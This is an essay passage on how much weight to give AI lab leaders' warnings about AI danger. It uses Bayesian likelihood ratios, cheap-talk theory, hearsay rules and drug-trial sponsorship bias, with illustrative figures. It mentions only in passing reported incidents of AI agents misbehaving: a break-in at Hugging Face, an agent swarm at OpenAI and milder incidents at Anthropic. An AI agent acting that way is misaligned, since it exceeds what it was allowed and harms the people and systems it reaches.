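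### What share prices can and cannot show

If warnings are good for business, one might expect the market to show it. Economists look for this kind of effect with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved on the day anyway, given the movement of the whole market, and treat the rest as the effect of the news. Suppose that the market falls by 1 per cent and that a certain chip maker usually moves one and a half times as much as the market. It should fall by 1.5 per cent. If it falls by 4 per cent, the news may account for the other 2.5. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

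This method is hard to apply to the September call to slow down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares, so there was no public share price from which to judge how investors thought the essay would affect either company. People could only watch related companies, such as Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most models run, or Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic but earn most of their money elsewhere. Amodei published the essay on a Saturday, when US markets were closed. By the time they opened on Monday, Altman and Musk had agreed with him, and political reactions soon followed, so any price movement that week combined the effects of all these events.

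Even a clear move in share prices would have been ambiguous. A fall in Nvidia's shares would suggest that investors expected the labs to buy fewer chips, but Anthropic could still have gained, since a truce that hurt its supplier could save it money. The theory of capture more specifically predicts that the companies behind the rules should gain value relative to the rivals that the rules would hold back. Now that Anthropic's shares trade, outsiders can begin to test that when legislators take up an actual bill. Prices would still show only what investors expect to earn, not why Amodei wrote the essay, and investors have no special knowledge of whether AI will escape human control.

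### Sincere and self-interested at once

The accusation of regulatory capture predates the September essay. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, testified beside Altman in May 2023 and warned senators that burdensome rules could shut out small companies while achieving little. That October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. Sacks made the same charge in September 2026. But Marcus wants strong regulation and fears that the companies will spoil it, whereas LeCun and Sacks think the danger itself is exaggerated.

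Alexander considers all such theories refuted. He calls the plots dumb and argues that researchers without a stake are just as worried, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. If he is right, that refutes the claim that the leaders invented the danger to make money. It is a weaker reply to Marcus, because a person can form a belief honestly and later discover that it is profitable. Money could then affect when he speaks, which dangers he emphasizes and which rules he recommends.

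Even economists who usually distrust regulation have been unwilling to call this capture. Alex Tabarrok argued in "What regulatory capture actually looks like" that the standard model does not fit the AI companies. His fellow blogger Tyler Cowen (2026) agreed in "The correct model of AI CEO behavior" and proposed another. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he describes Amodei, Altman and Musk as rivals who already have plenty of money, don't trust one another with very powerful AI, and each sincerely think the world would be best off if their own company won. So when they plead altruism, Cowen writes, "you should actually believe them", even though their plans also serve their own interests.

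Cowen's account fits the behaviour of people who warn about a race while competing in it. It should also make listeners more careful about each leader's belief that his own company would be the best winner. Amodei, Altman and Musk cannot all be right about this, so at least two of them sincerely hold a mistaken belief that flatters them. But they agree that the technology is dangerous, and they can all be right about that. It would therefore be reasonable to take them more seriously on the danger than on who should be allowed to build the technology and under what rules. Cowen would like the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly level.

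### The stakes of those who deny the danger

People who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has called the mood behind the September essay "doomerism". According to Fat Tail Daily, President Trump telephoned him during a technology conference to call the proposal a conspiracy that favours China, and Huang nodded along. Nvidia earns money when AI companies race each other to buy chips, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. It profits most if its customers believe that AI is immensely powerful and quite safe. Huang would have reason to promote that belief whether or not it was true, so his dismissal is weak evidence against the warnings.

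Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday predictions about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, as Meta's president of global affairs, later said that present problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta has built much of its AI strategy on open models, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Rules that required a developer to monitor or withdraw a dangerous model would so be harder for Meta to satisfy than for Anthropic, which runs its models on computers it controls. Clegg's argument also shows that companies can use the distraction theory in reverse, since a company that wanted to avoid rules about future models would have good reason to say that people should concentrate on the present.

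LeCun has left Meta and now runs his own AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion. He has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and his company is pursuing a different approach. If investors and legislators came to believe the leading labs' models were close to taking over the internet, his approach would look less necessary, and strict rules on advanced AI might eventually cover his own products. His scepticism began before he had the company, but not before Meta started paying him. As with Amodei, his stake matters only for claims that outsiders would have to take on trust.

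Sacks has financial and political reasons to oppose the proposals. He is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists profit when young companies can build and sell products without waiting for permission. He also helped shape the Trump administration's AI policy, so if the danger turned out to be serious, people would ask why he had resisted rules against it. These interests don't refute his objection to a cartel, which anyone can check against the text of a proposed agreement. But they mean that his assurance that the danger is a pretext should carry no more weight than Amodei's assurance that it is real, and probably less on technical matters, because Sacks has not spent years in a lab watching the models.

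## How much one interested warning should move a belief

The mechanic recommended new brake pads for 30 per cent of the cars that did not need them. He could be honest but often misjudge wear, or he could judge it well but sometimes lie for his commission. Either way, the driver's odds of needing new pads are the same. With a lab leader, it helps to assess honesty and judgement separately, because outsiders learn about them from different evidence and because the leader's interests may affect only one of them.

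### A model with two kinds of speaker

Suppose a lab leader is either sincere or strategic, where a strategic speaker says whatever serves his interests. The listener can't tell which he is, so she assigns probability s to his being sincere. A sincere speaker can be mistaken, so he warns with probability h if the danger is real and with a lower probability f if it is not. A strategic speaker warns with probability g in both cases, because the facts don't affect his choice.

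A warning could come from either kind of speaker. If the danger is real, the chance of hearing one is sh + (1 − s)g, and if it is not, the chance is sf + (1 − s)g. Dividing the one by the other gives

likelihood ratio = (sh + (1 − s)g) ÷ (sf + (1 − s)g)

Let s be 0.5, h 0.8 and f 0.2, and let the listener's prior be 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. These figures are illustrative, not estimates about any real person.

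If warning benefits strategic speakers, they will nearly always warn, so let g be 0.9. The ratio is then (0.40 + 0.45) ÷ (0.10 + 0.45), or about 1.55, which raises a 10 per cent belief to 14.7 per cent. If warning hurts the speaker, let g be 0.05. The ratio is then 0.425 ÷ 0.125 = 3.4, which raises the same belief to 27.4 per cent. If the listener is certain that the speaker is sincere, g drops out of the formula and the ratio is h ÷ f = 4, which raises the belief to 30.8 per cent.

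| Probability that the speaker is sincere | Ratio if warning pays | 10% becomes | Ratio if warning hurts | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 10.6% | 1.92 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 1.55 | 14.7% | 3.40 | 27.4% |
| 90% | 3.00 | 25.0% | 3.92 | 30.3% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 30.8% | 4.00 | 30.8% |

Doubts about a speaker's sincerity matter much more when the warning serves his interests. A listener who goes from 50 to 90 per cent confident that he is sincere should raise her estimate of the probability that the warning is true by about ten percentage points if the warning benefits him, but by only three if it hurts him. So the long argument over whether Altman or Amodei means what he says matters mainly to people who think warnings are good for business.

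Sincerity cannot raise the ratio above h ÷ f, which measures how well the speaker's beliefs follow the facts. Suppose a speaker is certainly sincere but worries easily, so that he would warn in 80 per cent of cases where there is danger and 60 per cent where there is none. His ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33, and his warning raises a 10 per cent belief in the danger only to 12.9 per cent. His warning deserves less weight than that of the better-informed speaker who profited from warning and had only an even chance of being honest.

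A listener who looks at a lab leader's interests will probably also be unsure whether warning helps the leader. If she thinks g is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.05, she should put the average, 0.475, into the formula, which gives a ratio of 1.89. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 2.47, which is too high because a strategic speaker is more likely to warn when warning is in their interest, so hearing a warning makes the higher value of g more likely.

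The warning should also change her view of the speaker. With a prior of 10 per cent, a sincere speaker warns 26 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). If a strategic speaker warns 90 per cent of the time, a warning lowers the probability that this speaker is sincere from 50 to 22 per cent. If a strategic speaker warns only 5 per cent of the time, a warning raises that probability to 84 per cent. Sceptics are therefore reasonable to trust an executive less after a profitable warning. But they would be wrong to then discount the same warning again, because the ratio of 1.55 already allows for the chance that he is strategic.

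In this model, it is a mistake to take an executive's alarm as a sign that there is nothing to fear, as some people do. The top of the fraction exceeds the bottom by s(h − f), which is positive if there is any chance that the speaker is sincere and if sincere speakers warn more often when the danger is real. A warning would count against the danger only if strategic speakers warned more often when the danger was absent. They might do so if a real danger would bring inspectors who closed the company down, while an imaginary one would bring only publicity. If they warned about 90 per cent of imaginary dangers and 20 per cent of real ones, the ratio would fall to 0.91.

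Political scientists have found a similar effect among voters, some of whom like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him. Many attribute this to motivated reasoning. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, described conditions under which a rational voter could react the same way to a possibly biased source. Anyone who claims that Amodei's warnings are evidence of safety needs to show that similar conditions hold, and should be able to explain why he would have kept quiet about a real threat.

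### Silence and denial

A speaker who passes up a profitable warning probably sees nothing to warn about, so silence should lower a listener's estimate of the danger. On the same figures, a speaker who profits from warning stays silent 15 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 45 per cent of the time when it is not. The ratio for silence is 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 0.33, which lowers the probability of danger from 10 to 3.6 per cent.

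A denial is weaker evidence when it comes from someone whose business depends on it. When warning would hurt them, speakers decline to warn 57.5 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 87.5 per cent of the time if it is not. Declining to warn therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.66, which lowers a 10 per cent belief in the danger to 6.8 per cent. Huang of Nvidia is roughly in this position when he dismisses talk of slowing down. If he warned instead, and the same inputs applied to him, his warning would have a ratio of 3.4.

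When warning pays, the listener expects a warning 58 per cent of the time and silence 42 per cent of the time. Weighted by those chances, her two possible updated beliefs, 14.7 per cent after a warning and 3.6 per cent after silence, average to the 10 per cent she started with. She therefore cannot reasonably let warnings raise her worry unless silence would lower it.

Silence is harder to interpret in practice than in the model, where the speaker has only two options. A chief executive may say nothing because he is preparing a share sale and his lawyers have told him to avoid the subject. The ratio of 0.33 applies only when the listener had good reason to expect him to speak.

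### What survives in cheap talk

In his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume listed an interest in the matter among the reasons for doubting witnesses, along with doubtful character and contradictions between witnesses. He weighed the reliability of the testimony against the improbability of the event, much as a listener now weighs a likelihood ratio against a prior. On this approach, an interest reduces the weight of testimony but doesn't make it worthless. Economists later worked out the size of the reduction for cases where speaker and listener each know what the other is trying to do.

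Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the best-known model, in which a well-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

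Suppose an executive knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The public considers every level equally likely and wants to guess as accurately as it can, but the executive wants the guess to be 10 points too high. If people took his figure at face value, he would add 10. They would learn to subtract 10, he would then add 20, and his figures would soon mean nothing.

A lab leader who wants the public to overestimate a danger by 10 points on a 100-point scale can still honestly describe it as "modest" or "serious". Suppose people take "modest" to mean 0 to 30, and therefore guess 15, and take "serious" to mean 30 to 100, and guess 65. If he knows that the level is 20, he wants them to guess 30. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so he says "modest". If the level is 40, he wants them to guess 50, which is closer to 65, so he says "serious". He has no reason to lie in either case,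 but the public cannot tell a danger of 35 from one of 95.

If the speaker wanted to push the public's guess up by only 2 points, his vocabulary could have as many as five grades. If he wanted to push it up by 25 or more, the public could learn nothing from his words. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that, under certain assumptions, talk becomes more informative as the interests of speaker and listener become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem.

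In the example, "serious" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "modest". When a speaker gains from alarm, his words for great dangers are less precise than his words for small ones, because the stronger words are the ones he is tempted to misuse. Listeners therefore shouldn't read exact shades of meaning into the choice between "catastrophic" and "existential" by an executive who gains from warning. It is more useful to ask what he would have said about a danger half as large.

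The public may also ignore the executive completely, and if he knows this, he has no reason to choose his words with care. Neither side gains from that. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under the same assumptions, both sides would prefer the outcome with the most ranges before the sender learns the facts. A lab leader who expects to have real dangers to report one day therefore loses something if the public gets used to hearing his warnings as advertisements.

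In the standard cheap-talk model, the receiver knows exactly how biased the sender is, but people disagree about whether warnings help or harm Anthropic. Some of Amodei's claims also aren't cheap talk, because evaluators with access could check what he says about Anthropic's own engineering.

### Advisers who speak against their own leaning

Bias doesn't always reduce the value of advice. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, examined how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advisers, and Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy. Myers argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

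Suppose a senator thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and would vote for a costly law only if that chance reached 50 per cent. Her neutral adviser warns about 80 per cent of real dangers and 20 per cent of imaginary ones. His warning raises her estimate to 30.8 per cent, so she votes against the law whether or not he warns her. Another adviser dislikes regulation and warns only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens with 40 per cent of real dangers and 4 per cent of imaginary ones. Because he is ten times as likely to warn about a real danger as an imaginary one, his warning raises her estimate to 52.6 per cent. Only he could change her vote, even though he misses more real dangers than the neutral adviser.

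Calvert showed that, under reasonable conditions, a rational person should sometimes seek out advisers who share her leaning, a practice called selective exposure. This is often closed-minded, but a person who already doubts that AI is dangerous learns most from sources who also doubt it, provided that she would change her mind if they changed theirs. She would learn more from a warning by LeCun than from another essay by Amodei.

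The reluctant adviser's leaning means he needs more evidence, but what he says still depends on the evidence, whereas the strategic speaker in the two-type model ignores it. An executive who loses money by warning could be either, and if he is a reluctant adviser, his warning would deserve a higher ratio than the 3.4 calculated earlier.

Outsiders also have to choose between informed people with a stake and neutral people who know less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between an aligned adviser who knows less and a better-informed one who is more biased. At some levels of bias, the leader does best to dismiss the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. She should drop the informed one only when the bias is larger still. The model does not fit the public exactly, since nobody can stop independent researchers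 from speaking, but it suggests that a neutral outsider is not always the better guide.

### Claims that a listener can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theory in this field into two traditions. One studies cheap talk. The other assumes that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, as when a company can publish an audited figure or keep it private.

When claims can be checked, a listener can learn a great deal even from a speaker she distrusts. Suppose that every AI company tests how easily its model could break into a network, that auditors confirm the scores from 1 (least dangerous) to 10, and that companies want the public to think their models harmless. If the public assumed that a silent company had an average score of 5.5, every company with a score of 5 or less would publish. The silent companies would then have scores from 6 to 10, with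 an average of 8, so those with 6 and 7 would publish too. The same reasoning would lead companies with an 8 and then a 9 to publish, until only those with a 10 had nothing to gain by it. A sensible listener would therefore assume the worst about a company that kept its score private.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a reader may not need a rival party to correct an interested one if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the interested party's preferences. If she lacks that knowledge, competition between interested parties will not generally make up for it, although it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

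Readers of AI companies' announcements often don't know which tests a company has run, so they can't tell a hidden result from a test that never took place. They may also be unsure which result the company would want to hide. For example, Anthropic might keep quiet about a low score on a hacking test to impress investors, or about a high one to avoid regulation. An outside rule requiring every company to run and report the same tests would remove both problems.

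### Statements against interest in court

Courts have to decide which interested people to believe. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered in court to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for a statement that harms the speaker's own interests if the speaker is unavailable as a witness, for instance because he has died or refuses to testify.

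The court asks whether a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement only if he believed it to be true, because it was so contrary to his financial or property interests when he made it, or so likely to expose him to liability or destroy a claim he had against someone else. An insincere person would have kept quiet, so in the two-type model the court is looking for statements with a very low g.

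The committee that drafted the rule assumed that people do not make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true" (notes reprinted by GovInfo, 2013). Older common law had recognized only harm to money or property. The committee added legal liability and wanted to include statements that would expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace. The rule in force does not mention disgrace, so a professor whose warnings about AI made colleagues laugh at him would not meet the test.

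The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows how easily a listener can apply this reasoning too widely. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted that he was transporting it but said that it belonged to a man named Williamson, and then refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The trial court let an agent repeat what Harris had told him. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the hearsay exception covers only remarks that themselves damage the speaker. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine could qualify, but naming a bigger criminal might have earned him a shorter sentence.

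Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris had done so, since he later withdrew part of his first account. Four justices thought none of his statements should qualify. He had been caught with the drugs in the car, so he conceded little by admitting to them.

In Amodei's September essay, too, only some remarks hurt his company. His admission of milder incidents at Anthropic can reasonably be counted as a statement against interest. His longer account of the swarm at OpenAI describes a competitor's failure, and his forecast and proposals may help or harm Anthropic. The candour of the admission is not a reason to give the rest of the essay more weight.

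How far a statement goes against the speaker's interests also depends on the setting. The drafting committee noted that a suspect in custody might confess and implicate someone else to curry favour with the authorities, while the same words to an acquaintance could be a genuine statement against interest. A chief executive testifying before senators who may soon regulate him is in a similar position to the suspect. Telling a large customer that his company's agents were unsafe would be stronger evidence.

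The legal exception decides only whether a jury may hear a statement, not whether the jury should believe it. In criminal cases where the statement exposes the speaker to prosecution, the court must also find corroboration, and since December 2024 it must consider any other evidence that supports or undermines the statement. Some courts had refused to consider such evidence, according to the committee note on the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*.

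Even a perfect statement against interest mostly shows that the speaker believed it. That is often enough for a confession, because someone like Harris is in a position to know whether there is cocaine in his suitcase. Nobody is in a position to know what AI agents will be able to do next year. In the two-type model, proof of sincerity raises s to 1, but the ratio still cannot exceed h ÷ f.

### How large the discount is in drug research

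Researchers have measured the effect of a financial stake most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017 version), a Cochrane systematic review, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies funded by others.

Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as unsponsored studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the results and low for the conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

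Even if sponsorship makes favourable results only 1.27 times as common, it can make each one much weaker evidence. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent studies favour 80 per cent of those that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. A favourable independent study is then four times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't, and independent studies favour 50 per cent of all drugs. Sponsored studies would favour 1.27 times as many, or 63.5 per cent. If the whole difference came from studies that would favour the drug nine times in ten whatever its merits, these would have to make up about a third of sponsored studies. Sponsored studies would then favour 83 per cent of the drugs that work and 44 per cent of those that don't, so a favourable one would be only 1.9 times as likely for a drug that works.

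The true discount could also be zero. Companies may sponsor trials of their more promising drugs, as with the cancer studies Goldman cited, in which case a favourable sponsored study could be as reliable as any other. The factor of 1.27 is compatible with both explanations. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks of study quality cannot explain.

Other reviews give larger figures, partly because they use different measures. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, which covered research up to 2002, found an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. If independent studies favoured half of all drugs, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that sponsored studies favoured 80 per cent, or 1.6 times as many.

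*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent) and in about 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. When nearly every result is favourable, one more is weak evidence that a product works. If half of the products in those 303 trials had been useless, a favourable result would have been at most 1.19 times as likely for a useful product as for a useless one. Most of the products probably were useful, because the trials that doctors often cite tend to be successes. But an unfavourable result from a company testing its own drug would be striking, for the reason Calvert gave.

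Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or in selective reporting. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers unaware of who received which treatment. So technical quality is a poor guide to whether a financial stake has affected the message. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies (0.70 to 0.98), although only six papers had made this comparison.

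### What does not carry over to AI

The factor of 1.27 can't serve as a standard discount for lab leaders with money at stake. A drug company gains when a study favours its drug, so we know which way to correct. But people disagree about whether Anthropic gains from Amodei's warnings, and depending on the answer, the correction could be large or close to nothing.

Medical researchers also had trials they could compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most trial reports declare their funding, and that trials within one area are often similar enough to combine. Hundreds of studies have used these features to compare many thousands of trials. There are only a few leading AI companies, and their leaders' warnings differ in subject, wording and date. There is also no obvious comparison group, because people who know as much about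 an unreleased model as its developers usually work for the same company and often own shares in it.

A trial report also contains measurements that another team can try to repeat on new patients. A warning about the next year of AI is mostly interpretation, so it is more like a study's conclusions than its results. If the mismatch Cochrane found between results and conclusions also occurs in AI, readers should trust a lab's published test scores and incident logs more than its leader's account of what they mean.

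Researchers could measure part of the discount for AI directly. They could compare the results that companies publish about their own models with outside evaluators' results for the same models on the same tests, and count how often the company's version was more alarming or more reassuring. With enough pairs, they would learn which way the companies' reports lean and by how much. They could not do this for warnings of catastrophe, because there is no record of catastrophes and false alarms from which to calculate h and f.

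## How much agreement between rivals adds

Suppose the driver takes her car to two other garages before she pays for new brake pads. Each wants her business and could try to win it by telling her that the first mechanic is cheating her. If both say the pads are worn, she should be more confident that they are. But if all three garages earn the same commission on brake pads, they might all recommend new ones whatever they found.

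The public was in a similar position on 12 September 2026, when Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's essay within a day of its publication. Agreement among three competitors can be correlated testimony, meaning statements that tend to agree for a reason other than their truth, even when it looks like strong confirmation.

### Two readings of the same agreement

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have good reasons to contradict one another. Musk helped Altman found OpenAI, fell out with him and sued the company in 2024. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They compete for customers, researchers and investors, so when one of them says that AI agents are getting out of control, another could win business by replying that his own are not. Altman could have accused Amodei of exploiting OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face, and Musk could have said that the accident proved only that OpenAI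 was careless. If the danger were imaginary, one of them would have had the knowledge to expose it and a commercial reason to do so. Neither contradicted Amodei, which suggests that they believe he is right.

Adam Kinzinger, a former US congressman, drew the opposite lesson from the same events: "Rivals don’t agree that fast unless the deal is good for all of them." Companies that compete for customers can still share interests. Airlines undercut each other's fares but oppose the same fuel taxes. AI companies may all want rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, and may all want investors to think the technology is about to change everything. If so, each would endorse the warning whether or not it was true. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

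Kinzinger's argument works better against the proposals than against the warning. He writes about a deal, and companies tend to accept deals that suit them. He doesn't think the danger is fake, and he wants a national framework for regulating AI. To justify Ball's suspicion as well as Kinzinger's, a critic has to show that the companies would have agreed about the danger even if it did not exist.

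### Three speakers in the two-type model

The example with three speakers uses the same illustrative inputs. Each leader is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. Sincere leaders warn of 80 per cent of real dangers and 20 per cent of imaginary ones, while strategic leaders warn 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real. A single warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.55.

Suppose first that each leader is sincere or strategic independently of the others. The chance that any one of them warns is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85 if the danger is real, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 if it is not. Because they are independent, the chances multiply:

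likelihood ratio = 0.85³ ÷ 0.55³ = 0.614 ÷ 0.166 = 3.69

The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 3.69 to 9, so the probability rises from 10 to 29 per cent.

Now suppose that one shared motive makes all three strategic, or that it is absent and all three are sincere, with even chances. Three sincere leaders all warn with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the danger is real and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is not. Three strategic leaders all warn with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 either way. The ratio is therefore

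(0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.729) ÷ (0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.729) = 0.6205 ÷ 0.3685 = 1.68

Three warnings raise the listener's prior of 10 per cent to only 15.8 per cent, about one percentage point more than a single warning does. She mostly learns about the speakers. At that prior, all three leaders would warn roughly 6 per cent of the time if they were sincere and 73 per cent if they were strategic, so three warnings should cut her confidence that they are sincere from 50 to 7 per cent.

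Neither calculation accounts for the rivals' incentive to contradict each other. Suppose that once Amodei has spoken, a strategic Altman or Musk would gain more by calling him an alarmist, and so would agree only 5 per cent of the time. Each agreement then has a ratio of 3.4, the same as a warning from a single speaker who would be hurt by giving it. If their motives are independent, the three statements have a combined ratio of 1.55 × 3.4 × 3.4, or about 17.9.

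| Who warns, and what would pay | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One leader, and warning pays | 1.55 | 14.7% |
| Three leaders with a shared motive, and warning pays | 1.68 | 15.8% |
| Three leaders with independent motives, and warning pays | 3.69 | 29.1% |
| Three leaders with independent motives, and the second and third gain by contradicting the first | 17.9 | 66.5% |

So the same three statements could be strong evidence or almost none. To choose between the rows, an outsider has to ask what a dishonest rival would have said on that particular question, rather than count the speakers.

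### Where the three companies compete

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI compete most directly over whose models customers can trust. A company that admits its own agents have misbehaved gives its competitors something to use in a sales meeting. Agreement is therefore most informative when each leader says the problem exists in his own company. OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, and Amodei admitted to milder incidents at Anthropic. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", which is not an admission about xAI.

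They would also be rivals over the details of a slowdown, because a company in the lead would want a rule that preserved its lead, while a company behind would want time to catch up. If all three accepted the same numerical limit on training, at least one would probably be giving something up. In September they agreed on a general direction, which left each free to fight over the limit later.

On other questions the rivals' interests are closer. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares within a year, according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times. Companies about to sell shares have no reason to dispute that AI is becoming very powerful. All the labs would also save money if none of them had to race. When three leaders agree that progress is astonishingly fast, or that the government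 should help them coordinate, a listener should give their agreement little more weight than one leader's statement.

The shared interest does not always favour warning, however. Reuters, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, says that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world, or else to shape the rules as they are written. It adds that federal requirements could reduce profits by slowing the release of new models. Weeks before, Musk and Altman had joined Zuckerberg and Huang at a gathering of G20 technology ministers, where the US government urged other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI.

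If the companies want less regulation, a shared motive would lead strategic leaders to keep quiet. If each warned only 5 per cent of the time, three strategic leaders would all warn in about one in 8,000 cases, and the ratio for three warnings would rise from 1.68 to 63. Critics who say that the companies have the same incentives therefore still have to show that those incentives favour alarm.

A company can want light regulation in general and still prefer a particular burdensome rule that would hurt its competitors more. This motive is more plausible for a proposal with a specific text than for a one-line endorsement, because without a text the company can't tell whom the rule would burden.

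### What a second speaker has to add

Goldman turns his point about experts who merely echo others into a test that needs no guesses about motives. If X and Y are the speakers and H is the claim, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if they are as likely to endorse another person's claim when it is false as when it is true. Such a person need not be a devoted follower. If Musk endorsed 40 per cent of Amodei's true claims and 40 per cent of his false ones, Musk's endorsement would cancel out of the likelihood ratio and add no evidence.

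There are two ways to meet the condition. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness or laboratory does. Or Y may hear X's reasons, look for weaknesses that X missed, and agree only after finding none.

Amodei relied on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither his account nor Musk's endorsement adds independent evidence about it. The companies could provide more independent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, because each can measure how much its own unreleased models help its engineers. Measurements from three companies would be largely separate observations, but Musk's post contained no figures from xAI. When a leader endorses a warning, outsiders can look for information in the endorsement that was not already in the warning. If there is none, they have no sign that the leader checked the warning's claims.

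The philosopher David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He thinks the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. An echo could be informative because people choose whom to follow, and some choose well. If xAI's engineers would have talked Musk out of endorsing a claim they knew to be false, his short post also reflects some of their judgement.

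Coady nevertheless finds an important truth behind Goldman's principle, and explains it using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people give their opinions in turn, after hearing the earlier ones. Once two or three have agreed, the next person may sensibly go along even if her own information points the other way, so later listeners learn nothing about that information from her agreement. This is a reason to give Altman's and Musk's September statements less weight than Amodei's, and to look at what they had said before he published. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", as The Straits Times recalls, and Musk signed the letter asking for a pause that year. Both therefore believed in the danger before Amodei's essay, but their support for his plan is much more likely to have followed his lead.

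### Counting correlated sources

Each additional source adds less information when its mistakes tend to coincide with those of the others. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of sources.

Suppose that n forecasters estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate. Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, so that r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Averaging n unrelated estimates divides the variance, which measures the typical squared error, by n. If the errors are correlated, the average of the estimates has a variance of

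(variance of one estimate) × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Independent forecasters would achieve the same variance if there were this many of them:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three sources with a correlation of 0.8 count as 3 ÷ 2.6, or 1.15, independent sources. Adding more sources raises that number towards a limit of 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here.

Clemen and Winkler point out that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. In the example, a fourth lab leader like the first three would raise the effective number from 1.15 to 1.18. An equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.15. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) also examines how much one more correlated expert contributes.

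The formula also helps in judging open letters. Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July for a mechanism to slow AI development. A thousand signatures count as 1.25 independent opinions at a correlation of 0.8, and as about five at 0.2. The number of signatures also shows that the concern is widespread inside the companies, which matters to anyone who has to manage or regulate them.

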